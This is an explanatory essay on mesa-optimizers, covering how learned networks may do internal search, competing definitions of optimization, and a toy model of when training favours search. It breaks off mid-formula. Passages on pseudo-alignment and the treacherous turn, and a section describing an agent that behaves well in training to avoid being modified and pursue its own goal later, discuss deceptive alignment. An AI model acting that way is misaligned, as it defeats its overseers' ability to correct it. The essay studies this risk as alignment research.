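# Learned optimization and the conditions that favor mesa-optimizers

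## Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that itself performs optimization. Given an input, it compares candidate actions or plans and picks the one that scores best on some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. A trained network can also do well by using heuristics, which are rules that map features of a situation to a response without comparing candidates. It is an open question which features of the task, the network and the training process favor a mesa-optimizer over a collection of heuristics.

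The question matters for safety because a system could become a powerful optimizer without its programmers intending it. It could also optimize a different criterion from the one its programmers trained it on, and the difference might show only after training, in situations that training did not cover.

### How training selects a network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Programmers choose the form of the function and a way to score its performance, then use an algorithm, usually gradient descent, to set the weights. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the score fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The programmers eventually stop training and keep the current weights. Training is therefore a search through possible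 networks, and nobody decides in advance what method the resulting network will use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, the activations, and passes on a transformed list. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, layer $\ell$ adds two contributions to the activations $h_{\ell-1}$ that it receives:

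$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term mostly moves information between positions in the input, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) term transforms the information at each position. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any search it completes within one forward pass has to fit into that many steps.

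Much of the discussion of mesa-optimizers concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. The function that takes the agent's current state and gives its next action is the policy, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

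$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the faster agent scores slightly higher.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides reinforcement learning methods into model-free and model-based. Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods learn a model of the environment, which predicts the results of each action, and then derive a policy from it, for instance by looking ahead through possible futures. (Researchers also call the trained network itself a "model".) These labels describe the training method, not what the trained network computes, so a network trained with a model-free method might still plan internally. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search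 into its network, and suggested that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm on its own.

### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for candidates that an objective function rates highly. The system must also contain that function in a form that is "explicitly represented". The definition therefore depends on a system's internal structure. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on an objective. Planning algorithms are optimizers too, but image classifiers generally are not, however thoroughly training has optimized them.

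Their standard illustration is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed it. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which gives much of the credit for it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a definition under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The cap meets that definition because far more water stays in the bottle than would without it. Filan admitted that the case is not decisive, because one could reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than "optimizer" is. Filan therefore added the example of a liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. Without a liver its owner would die and earn nothing, so the definition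 absurdly makes the liver an optimizer of its owner's bank balance.

Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the system's internal algorithm, ideally in a way that lets someone check for optimization without running the system. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that achieved this. The 2019 definition refers to the internal algorithm, as Filan recommended, but it gives no test for when a network's activations amount to a "search" or an "explicitly represented" objective. Some researchers prefer definitions based on behavior.

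The base optimizer is the training process, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to choose among networks, such as a loss or the expected return. The algorithm it finds is called the learned algorithm. If that algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidates is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training.

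A system's behavioral objective is the objective it appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. More formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions. Every system has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense. A bottle cap's, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to have more meaningful behavioral objectives because they assumed that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective. They acknowledged that this was an assumption and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective.

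### A maze agent built three ways

Suppose a programmer trains an agent on 1,000 mazes of 100 cells each, with a green arrow marking every exit. The agent receives the map and its position, and outputs one step. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, with a discount factor of 0.99. The base optimizer is the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the base objective is the expected return on these mazes. Only the learned algorithm will change in this example, while the base optimizer and base objective stay the same.

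In the first version, the agent is a lookup table with 100,000 rows, one for every combination of maze and position. Each row holds a move, and training corrects the moves until they all follow the shortest route. When the agent runs, it looks up its row and makes that move. It performs perfectly on the training mazes, but it compares no options and contains no criterion for comparing them, because all the comparing took place during training. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model like this "will never be a mesa-optimizer". It therefore has no mesa-objective, but it does have a behavioral objective, since anyone who watched it in the 1,000 training mazes would say that it was heading for the exit by the quickest route. In a new maze it has no trained row to consult, so it no longer appears to pursue that objective.

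The second version follows walls. It turns right where it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and otherwise turns back. This rule solves any maze without loops, including mazes not seen in training, so it generalizes far better than the table. It is still a heuristic, because the agent responds directly to each situation without considering routes. Its behavioral objective is again something like reaching the exit, although it often enters dead ends. In a maze with loops, it can circle the same block of wall forever even though its map shows the exit. Detours also reduce its discounted reward, so a network that found shorter routes would score higher, if training could find one.

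The third version searches for a path. It marks its own cell 0, the open cells next to it 1, the cells next to those 2, and so on until it reaches a cell that passes a certain test. Then it traces the route back and takes the first step. This agent generates candidate routes, evaluates them and selects the shortest one that passes, so this learned algorithm is a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the test plus the preference for fewer steps.

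In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger used the example of a maze in which a green arrow marks the exit during training. An agent that looks for the exit and an agent that looks for the arrow make the same moves in training and earn the same return. If someone then puts both agents in larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle, one goes to the exit and the other goes, just as competently, to the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues call the arrow-seeking agent pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. They call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the separate task of making the base objective match what the programmers want. If the programmer had wanted the agent to explore every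 corridor, rewarding it for reaching the exit would have been an outer alignment failure.

Identifying a mesa-objective from a system's internals also takes some care. Filan asked Hubinger about a deliberately perverse maze program in which a variable named as the utility measures path length and a function named as the maximizer minimizes it. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of what the names suggest, so the program selects for short paths. The mesa-objective depends on what the selection step favors, so a researcher who saw only the labels and not the implementation would get it backwards.

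### Why the evidence has to come from inside

The lookup table and both path searchers make the same moves on the training mazes, except possibly when two routes are equally short. Hubinger argues for a definition based on mechanism because researchers cannot tell these agents apart by their behavior in training, although the agents would act very differently elsewhere. To find out which agent training has produced, researchers test it in new situations or examine its activations.

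Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations at one layer. For a maze agent, the probe might be trained to predict which cell the agent will occupy four steps later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues stress that probing alone does not in general give causal evidence.

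A causal intervention goes further by changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes as predicted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes the quantity of interest as $p(y \mid do(a^{(l)} = a'))$, the distribution of outputs $y$ after someone overwrites the activations at layer $l$ with $a'$. In the maze, the researcher could replace the activations that seem to encode a route through the left corridor with those for the right corridor. If the agent then turns right, the encoded route was guiding its steps, which would be good evidence of a stored plan. It would not yet establish search, since the network might have produced the route by a heuristic without comparing it with another. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

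### Mesa, meta and daemons

The term *mesa-optimization* is a play on *meta-optimization*. A meta-optimizer is a system designed to produce a good base optimizer, such as a learning system that tunes gradient descent, so it operates one level above the base optimizer. Mesa-optimization happens one level below the base optimizer and can arise without the designers intending it, on any task where running an optimization process helps the network score well. The 2019 paper translates *mesa* from Greek as "below". The same authors' serialized forum version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, translates it as "within", which is closer to the Greek.

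The authors warn against reading "within" to mean that a mesa-optimizer is a part of the network. It is the whole network, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". In the third maze agent, the network as a whole computes the path search, and there is no separate planner with its own purposes. Later usage has been looser. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. They identified a learning mechanism, spread over several layers, that adjusts an internal predictive model as the sequence unfolds, and they call this mechanism the mesa-optimizer. In the 2019 sense, the mesa-optimizer would be the whole transformer. A report that someone has found a mesa-optimizer in a transformer may therefore concern a mechanism that fits a predictor to its input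 rather than an agent that plans.

The idea of mesa-optimization predates the term. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. The earlier term, "optimization daemon", comes from Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles that probably dates from 2016. It describes how heavy optimization pressure could "crystallize" a system into a new optimizer, and gives humans as an example of daemons produced by natural selection. According to the entry, the pressure in all systems of the time seemed too weak for this. The entry also proposed restricting the space of solutions as a safeguard, with the guess that a three-layer, non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon. Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the term,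 which they thought could mislead because it had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations.

### What the authors expected in 2019

Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations but did not demonstrate a case of mesa-optimization. They believed it would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and that inducing it in a 2019 system would probably require an artificial setup. Even then, they wrote, it would be hard to tell whether the attempt had worked, because interpretability was limited and "optimizer" had no precise general definition. They thought the closest existing work was meta-learning, in which researchers train a network on many tasks so that it learns new ones without changes to its weights.

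Two years later, on AXRP, Hubinger guessed that most trained systems still lacked this internal structure. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, has an obvious behavioral objective, winning the game. But Hubinger suspected that inside it was mostly an assortment of heuristics that training had selected for winning, with perhaps a little search. Asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger first answered "I have no idea", because nobody could yet look inside them well enough to check.

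## What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for candidates that score well on an explicit objective. Other definitions are based on a system's effect on its surroundings, the best explanation of its behavior, or its response when the consequences of its actions change. These definitions classify even ordinary cases differently, so a report that training has produced an optimizer may be true under one and false under another.

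Four systems illustrate the disagreements. The first is a thermostat that turns a heater on below 20°C and off above it. The second is the path finder from the maze example, which uses breadth-first search to find a route on its map before every step. The third is a chess network that maps a position to a move in a single forward pass, and the fourth is a person.

The mechanistic definition includes the path finder and excludes the thermostat, which stores a target temperature but never compares actions. Whether the chess network qualifies depends on what its layers compute, which nobody can determine just by watching it play. A person qualifies while comparing routes to the airport, but probably not while walking down the stairs.

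### Definitions based on effects

Alex Flint proposed a physical definition in 2020, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Discovering Agents*. Flint defines an optimizing system as a part of the world that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to a whole system, such as a thermostat together with its heater and room. This system qualifies because on a cold day the room ends up near 20°C from a wide range of starting temperatures, and the temperature recovers if someone opens a window for a minute.

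The path-finding agent and its maze together form an optimizing system, since the agent will still walk to the exit if someone moves it to another cell. But the search computation alone may fail the test, which a thermostat passes. Breadth-first search does not go back to correct a distance label that someone overwrites halfway through, so the route can come out wrong. Flint's example of a robust computation is using gradient descent to find the square root of two. If someone overwrites the current estimate during the run, later steps will pull it back toward 1.414.

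The chess network counts as an optimizer under this definition when the system includes a board and a weaker opponent, because play tends toward positions that are winning for the network from many different starting points. People easily count too, as in Flint's example of a team of builders who find a wall missing in the morning and rebuild it.

The definition also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizer. Flint accepted this and treated optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes the system a stronger optimizer, because it is then robust to more kinds of disturbance. A bottle cap does not qualify, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A harder problem is that the result depends on how the observer describes the system. Adding irrelevant variables that always reset to zero can make the basin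 arbitrarily large without changing the size of the target set. Kenton and colleagues also note that the definition does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a numerical measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering over them:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

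*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the result is $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits.

The four systems' scores on this measure depend heavily on which outcomes are counted as possible. If the outcomes are the 100 cells where the path finder could end up, reaching the exit is worth $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If they are all the sequences of 15 moves in four directions, and exactly one of them reaches the exit, reaching it is worth $\log_2 4^{15} = 30$ bits. A thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of its target, when the temperature could have been anywhere in a 40-degree range, scores 5.3 bits. A chess network or a person who wins a game scores only 1.6 bits if the possible outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss. The thermostat is clearly not a stronger optimizer than either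 of them, so scores are comparable only within one outcome space.

The measure also doesn't depend on how a system finds its result. The lookup table from the maze example scores the same 6.6 bits on its training mazes as the path finder. One early commenter objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials, so a program that generates a million random candidates and keeps the best gets the same score as one that finds that candidate immediately.

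The measure also depends on whose preferences are used. Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits when measured by preferences that rank that string first. Yudkowsky answered that an observer should attribute preferences to a system only when doing so shortens the total description of what happens and no simpler mechanical description does as well. A coin that always lands heads can be described in just those words, without attributing to it a preference for heads. Under this condition, the measure depends on which explanation of the system is best.

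### Definitions based on explanation and intervention

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it the intentional stance when an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, the attribution is justified when it helps with prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and predicts actions that serve it. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that a weighted mixture of devices and a weighted mixture of agents give to the observed actions. With equal prior odds,

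$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried it on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices chose each move based on the contents of the cell in front and the previous move, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. The agent description was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Going in circles and following walls were both classified as device behavior, so the wall-following maze agent would probably count as a device too. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so these classifications describe the paths and not the mechanism that produced them.

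Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. Their example closest to the chess network is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program. This network plays at a high level even without tree search. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it even though it is entirely reactive. This is the clearest conflict with the mechanistic definition, under which a purely reactive network is not an optimizer.

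MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a graded score. The score compares the system's actions with the predictions of a model that favors options of higher expected utility $U$:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the model picks the better option $d$ in situation $s$. The researcher chooses the $\beta$ that predicts the system best, then calculates goal-directedness by taking the average log probability of the system's actions and subtracting the average under uniform guessing. For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model gives an average log probability of −0.50 and guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the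 cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, not whether it is good.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. A thermostat that always makes the better choice between on and off scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the reliable mouse, while a chess network choosing among 30 legal moves could score up to 3.4. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The paper combines the intentional stance with evidence from a policy's internals, so the behavioral and mechanistic approaches can be used together.

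Kenton and colleagues object that a method like Orseau's considers only what a system does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks as if it were optimizing for a dry floor. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. In their mouse example, cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the experimenter changes this to 10%. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent with respect to the cheese.

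Whether they count a thermostat as an agent depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before and makes things worse. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same of most policies that come from reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts while the frozen policy generally does not. By the same reasoning, a frozen chess network will keep recommending the old moves if the rules for knights change, but a path finder that takes the rules of movement as an input will adapt as soon as someone updates them. So this test can distinguish some systems that search from some that do not, even though it is based only on behavior.

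| Definition | Thermostat | Path finder | One-pass chess network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes | Depends on its layers | While deliberating |
| Robust movement toward targets (Flint) | Yes, with its room | Yes, with its maze | Yes, with a weaker opponent | Yes |
| Best explained as an agent (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
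| Adapts to changed consequences (Kenton and colleagues) | Only with its designers | If someone updates its model | Only with its training process | Usually |

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski's response to the definition of mesa-optimizers, argues that the word "optimizer" covers two rather different things. A selection process can try many candidates. Simulated annealing, for example, builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it and tries another, and only the final output matters. A control process gets one attempt, so a heat-seeking missile must use the information from its sensors during the flight to steer its fins and hit the target.

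How one measures an optimizer's power depends on whether it is a selection process or a controller. A selection process has explicit candidates and an explicit scoring function, so an observer can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. With a controller, the observer has to decide what would have happened without it, and often has to guess its objective as well.

Demski thought that Hubinger and colleagues had restricted "optimizer" to selection and that this choice was not obviously right. The restriction excludes bottle caps, which nobody worries about, but also plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent target stored anywhere. A guided missile also falls outside the definition if it compares no alternatives, even if it models its target's position and calculates a course from a formula. Chess programs with tree search meet the definition,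 but Demski felt that systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage.

Demski offered no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and found problems with each attempt to sharpen it. The quality of feedback does not separate the two. Selection processes often get perfect feedback on each candidate, but stochastic gradient descent is selection with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Control also can't be defined by whether choices change later options. A gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but still has a control problem because each pull costs money. Demski's best attempt was that selection is offline, meaning only the end result matters, and control is online. Evolution looks like a counterexample because it is plainly selection, but its results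 matter in every generation.

Selection and control also contain each other. A tree-searching chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move, but it uses selection to choose each move. Gradient descent is a selection process that can produce controllers. A good search algorithm also has to solve a control problem, because each evaluation takes time and it must decide which candidate to examine next.

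When selection takes place inside a controller, its results are only as good as the model it searches. A path finder using last week's map may plan a route through a wall that someone built yesterday. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates a related distinction with a pile of rocks. One can compare the rocks directly on a balance scale, or weigh each one, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search that. Searching the spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as corrupted data or a scale that drifts during the weighing. Many feedback controllers, by contrast, work well even with a slightly wrong model of the system they control. Internal search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for steering the world successfully.

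### Mesa-controllers and harm without search

A mesa-controller is a trained network that steers toward an outcome through feedback without comparing candidate plans. It might be as simple as a thermostat, or it might respond in complicated ways to many features of its environment. Demski thought that such a system could powerfully pursue the wrong outcome but could not plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. He added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident about this.

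In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Matthew Barnett imagines an agent trained to land a spacecraft on landing pads that are all red. The agent learns three rules. If red ground is to the left, it fires its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it reverses the two figures, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35%. When the agent later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it flies competently to the crater.

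Barnett's example is only a thought experiment. It has the same structure as the case of the maze agent that heads for the green arrow, except that Barnett's agent contains no search. One could say that the agent is mistaken about where the landing pad is, or that its goal is to reach red ground. Barnett called the first description an anthropomorphization and thought the second worked equally well as a model. A commenter replied that attributing different goals to the agent is probably anthropomorphic too. More information about the terrain would not correct the agent's behavior under either description, because it has already located the red ground accurately.

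Hubinger replied that an agent like this is optimizing an objective that a switch statement determines, which fits the mesa-optimization framework. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if tails. The instruction describes this person better than an objective invented for them to maximize. Inventing objectives in this way, one could also say that a calculator maximizes the probability of outputting whatever its source code makes it output.

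Hubinger also thought, with some uncertainty, that only optimization would produce abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett disagreed, pointing out that the rules could call on arbitrarily complex subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. With that reply, Barnett gives up part of the original claim, since computing the route may well involve search. But the failure would come from the outer rules wrongly choosing Paris as the destination, even though the search correctly found the way there.

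A researcher who inspects a network for one objective and one search would miss the fault in Barnett's agent. Hubinger did not think that switch statements would make inspection much harder, because they are simple to read. He was more concerned about an objective that keeps changing in response to the system's own optimization, as he thought human objectives do. The lander example shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong outcome without search, but not how capable such an agent can become.

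### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) divides optimizers by when they do their computing. A direct optimizer solves each problem as it arrives. In situation $s$, it looks for the action

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

and starts afresh in the next situation. An amortized optimizer learns from many examples how to go straight from a problem to an answer. With examples $(s_i, a_i)$, training looks for parameters

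$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the example. At run time the system simply outputs $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. Reinforcement learning often has no dataset of correct actions, so model-free methods use rewards to adjust the policy instead. The result is still a function that responds in one pass.

The word "amortized" refers to spreading a large initial computation over many later uses. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead in chess by brute force means considering $30^4 = 810{,}000$ sequences, and the program has to do this again on its next turn. A trained network needs one forward pass per move. Suppose training takes $C$ operations, each search takes $k_s$ and each forward pass takes $k_p$. If the network's answers are good enough, using it saves computation overall after $C/(k_s - k_p)$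 decisions.

Direct and amortized optimizers should also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find actions unlike anything it has done before, because it derives them from its model and its objective. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its learned function generalizes. Millidge expects it to behave much as it did in training and therefore to be safer, with misgeneralization as the main danger. But behaving as it did in training can also lead an optimizer to fail. In the new terrain, Barnett's lander fires its thrusters to reach red ground, exactly as it did in training, and this takes it to the crater.

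Even with unlimited computing power, direct and amortized optimizers would give different answers. A direct optimizer would find the best solution available in its model, while an amortized optimizer would reproduce the distribution of solutions that its data supports as accurately as possible. Millidge uses the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. A perfect predictor of text from 2022 would write what people in 2022 might have guessed such a book contains.

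Many systems mix the two methods. In AlphaGo, a learned policy suggests promising moves, so the tree search can favor them over other legal moves. A learned value function estimates how good a position is, so the search does not have to play every game out to the end. Research on human decision-making finds that people also mix the methods, relying on habit in familiar tasks or under mental load, but able to plan when a task is new and they have attention to spare. Millidge notes that programs like AlphaGo combine the methods in a fixed way, whereas people seem to shift between them as needed.

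In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that appears inside a function trained to give amortized answers. This could happen if some problems are easiest to answer correctly by solving them at run time.

### One kind or a spectrum

A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying structure that explains many of their other properties, as atomic structure explains why gold conducts electricity and does not rust. If "optimizer" is a natural kind, researchers who find search in a network should be able to predict a good deal about how the network will behave. If the term is only a convenient label, they would do better to measure each property they care about separately.

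The argument for defining optimizers by their internal algorithm starts from what training selects. Filan suggested on AXRP that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior, so it might be easier to predict whether a trained network will behave like an optimizer than to predict its internal algorithm. Hubinger replied that many networks behave identically in training, and that inductive biases, such as a bias toward simple algorithms, determine which of them training produces. It is much easier to ask how simple a search algorithm is, or how easily gradient descent would find it, than to ask the same about "anything that someone could usefully describe as an optimizer", because that category includes networks whose internal algorithms have nothing in common. This seems right for theoretical arguments about which networks training favors, and it is a good reason to keep the mechanistic definition.

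Hybrid systems suggest that being an optimizer is a matter of degree. Suppose a chess program uses a learned policy to propose moves and then examines $N$ positions before choosing. With $N = 0$ it plays the policy's first choice, and with $N = 10{,}000$ it is clearly searching, but no particular value of $N$ turns it into an optimizer. Flint's robustness and MacDermott's score also vary by degree. Demski considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analyzing the same object rather than two types of object, since a game-playing program makes sense under both. People have also closely examined a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and still disagreed about whether it searches.

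The hybrid example shows only that the boundary is vague, though. $N$ still describes something real about the mechanism, and it helps to predict how well the program will play. "System that searches" therefore looks like a useful category despite its vague boundary. The competing definitions do undermine the broad sense of "optimizer", which doesn't look like a single category that covers a thermostat, a path finder and a person and supports the same conclusions about all three. Researchers have not agreed on this. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's wiki, lists the search for a formal definition among the group's core problems. It adds that even a correct definition might not let anyone check a given system in practice, so the group is also looking for workable approximations.

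### Predictions that depend on the mechanism

Some predictions about an agent hardly depend on whether it searches or follows rules. If it has flown to red craters in 1,000 varied simulations, it will probably do so in the next similar one in either case. Landing in the wrong place would also do the same damage. Developers who can test a system in the conditions where it will operate can make these predictions without settling what kind of optimizer it is.

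Competence in new situations is harder to predict from behavior, because the relevant tests may not exist yet. Knowing that a system searches helps only if we also know what its model covers. In a new maze with loops, the path finder will get out if its map is right, while the wall follower may circle forever. In a maze without loops, the wall follower will get out, but the path finder may not if its map is wrong.

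The mechanisms are easier to tell apart when the systems have extra time. A one-pass chess network gives the same move whether it has a second or an hour, because its computation ends after one pass. A tree search guided by the same network can use the hour to examine more positions. But improvement with time does not prove that a system searches. A long-division program gains another correct digit with every step and never compares alternatives. Some searches also stop improving. The path finder, for example, is finished once it has found the shortest route.

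Another possible test is whether a system's goal is easy to change. An easily changed goal is evidence of a separate target inside the system, which search may use but does not require. In the path finder, a programmer can replace the test for an exit with a test for a green arrow and leave the rest of the program unchanged. In the lookup table, the programmer might have to rewrite tens of thousands of rows. A thermostat's target is also easy to change, by turning a dial, but a thermostat does not search.

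Deception depends most on the mechanism. Hubinger described on AXRP an agent that wants the green arrow, works out that training will modify it unless it goes to the exit, and goes to the exit for now so it can pursue arrows later. To do this deliberately, an agent has to predict how its actions will affect its own future and choose accordingly. The red-seeking lander cannot do that, however well it flies. A network of heuristics might still behave well in training and badly afterwards if it had learned to respond to features that distinguish the two, but it would not have worked out the strategy itself.

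## Theoretical arguments about task diversity, planning horizon and sparse reward

Training on some tasks does not favor search. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has simple rules for perfect play, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by comparing moves. Hubinger and colleagues argued that task diversity is the main condition that favors search, because an agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situations does better to work out a response on the spot than to rely on responses learned in training. They supported this argument with a small mathematical model.

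### The 2019 toy model

The model measures optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky's formula does, so each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Performing at a given level takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training that tunes the network in advance or from search that the network does at run time.

Suppose an environment consists of $N$ instances, such as $N$ different mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can do $x$ bits of search in whatever instance it meets. The other $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning. Tuning for one instance is useless in the others, so each instance gets only $1/N$ of it. The agent faces one instance at a time, however, so it can put all $x$ bits of its search into that one. If training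 picks the $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization, then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

Raising $x$ by one bit adds one bit to every instance and removes $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning from each. Training should therefore keep putting bits into search until $f'(x) = N$ or the bits run out. The more instances there are, the more bits should go into search.

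Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified, so this example assumes $f(x) = x^2$, which makes each extra bit of search harder to build than the last, and $P = 10{,}000$. Then $2x = N$, so the best choice is $x = N/2$, up to a maximum of $x = 100$, which uses all of $P$.

| Instances $N$ | Search bits $x$ | Tuning bits per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
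| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search is hardly worth having. With 100 it supplies 40% of the total, and from 200 onward it supplies everything.

The gradual shift comes from the quadratic cost. If every bit of search costs the same number of training bits, so that $f(x) = kx$, the total becomes

$$\frac{P}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right).$$

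When $N < k$, the bracket is negative and the best network does no search. When $N > k$, it is positive and the best network does as much search as the budget allows, $x = P/k$. At $N = k$, every split is equally good. With $k = 50$, the best network gets 204 bits per instance in an environment of 49 instances, all from tuning, and 200 bits per instance in an environment of 51, all from search. Someone who tracked only performance might not notice this switch, because the score barely changes.

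### What the model assumes

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is that the instances share no structure that a heuristic could exploit. Instances of a real task usually do. For example, the wall-following rule solves every maze without loops, and learning it takes the same amount of optimization whether there are ten such mazes or a million.

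A small change to the formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the tuning helps in every instance, and only the rest has to be split between them. Then $N$ in the formula gives way to an effective number of instances,

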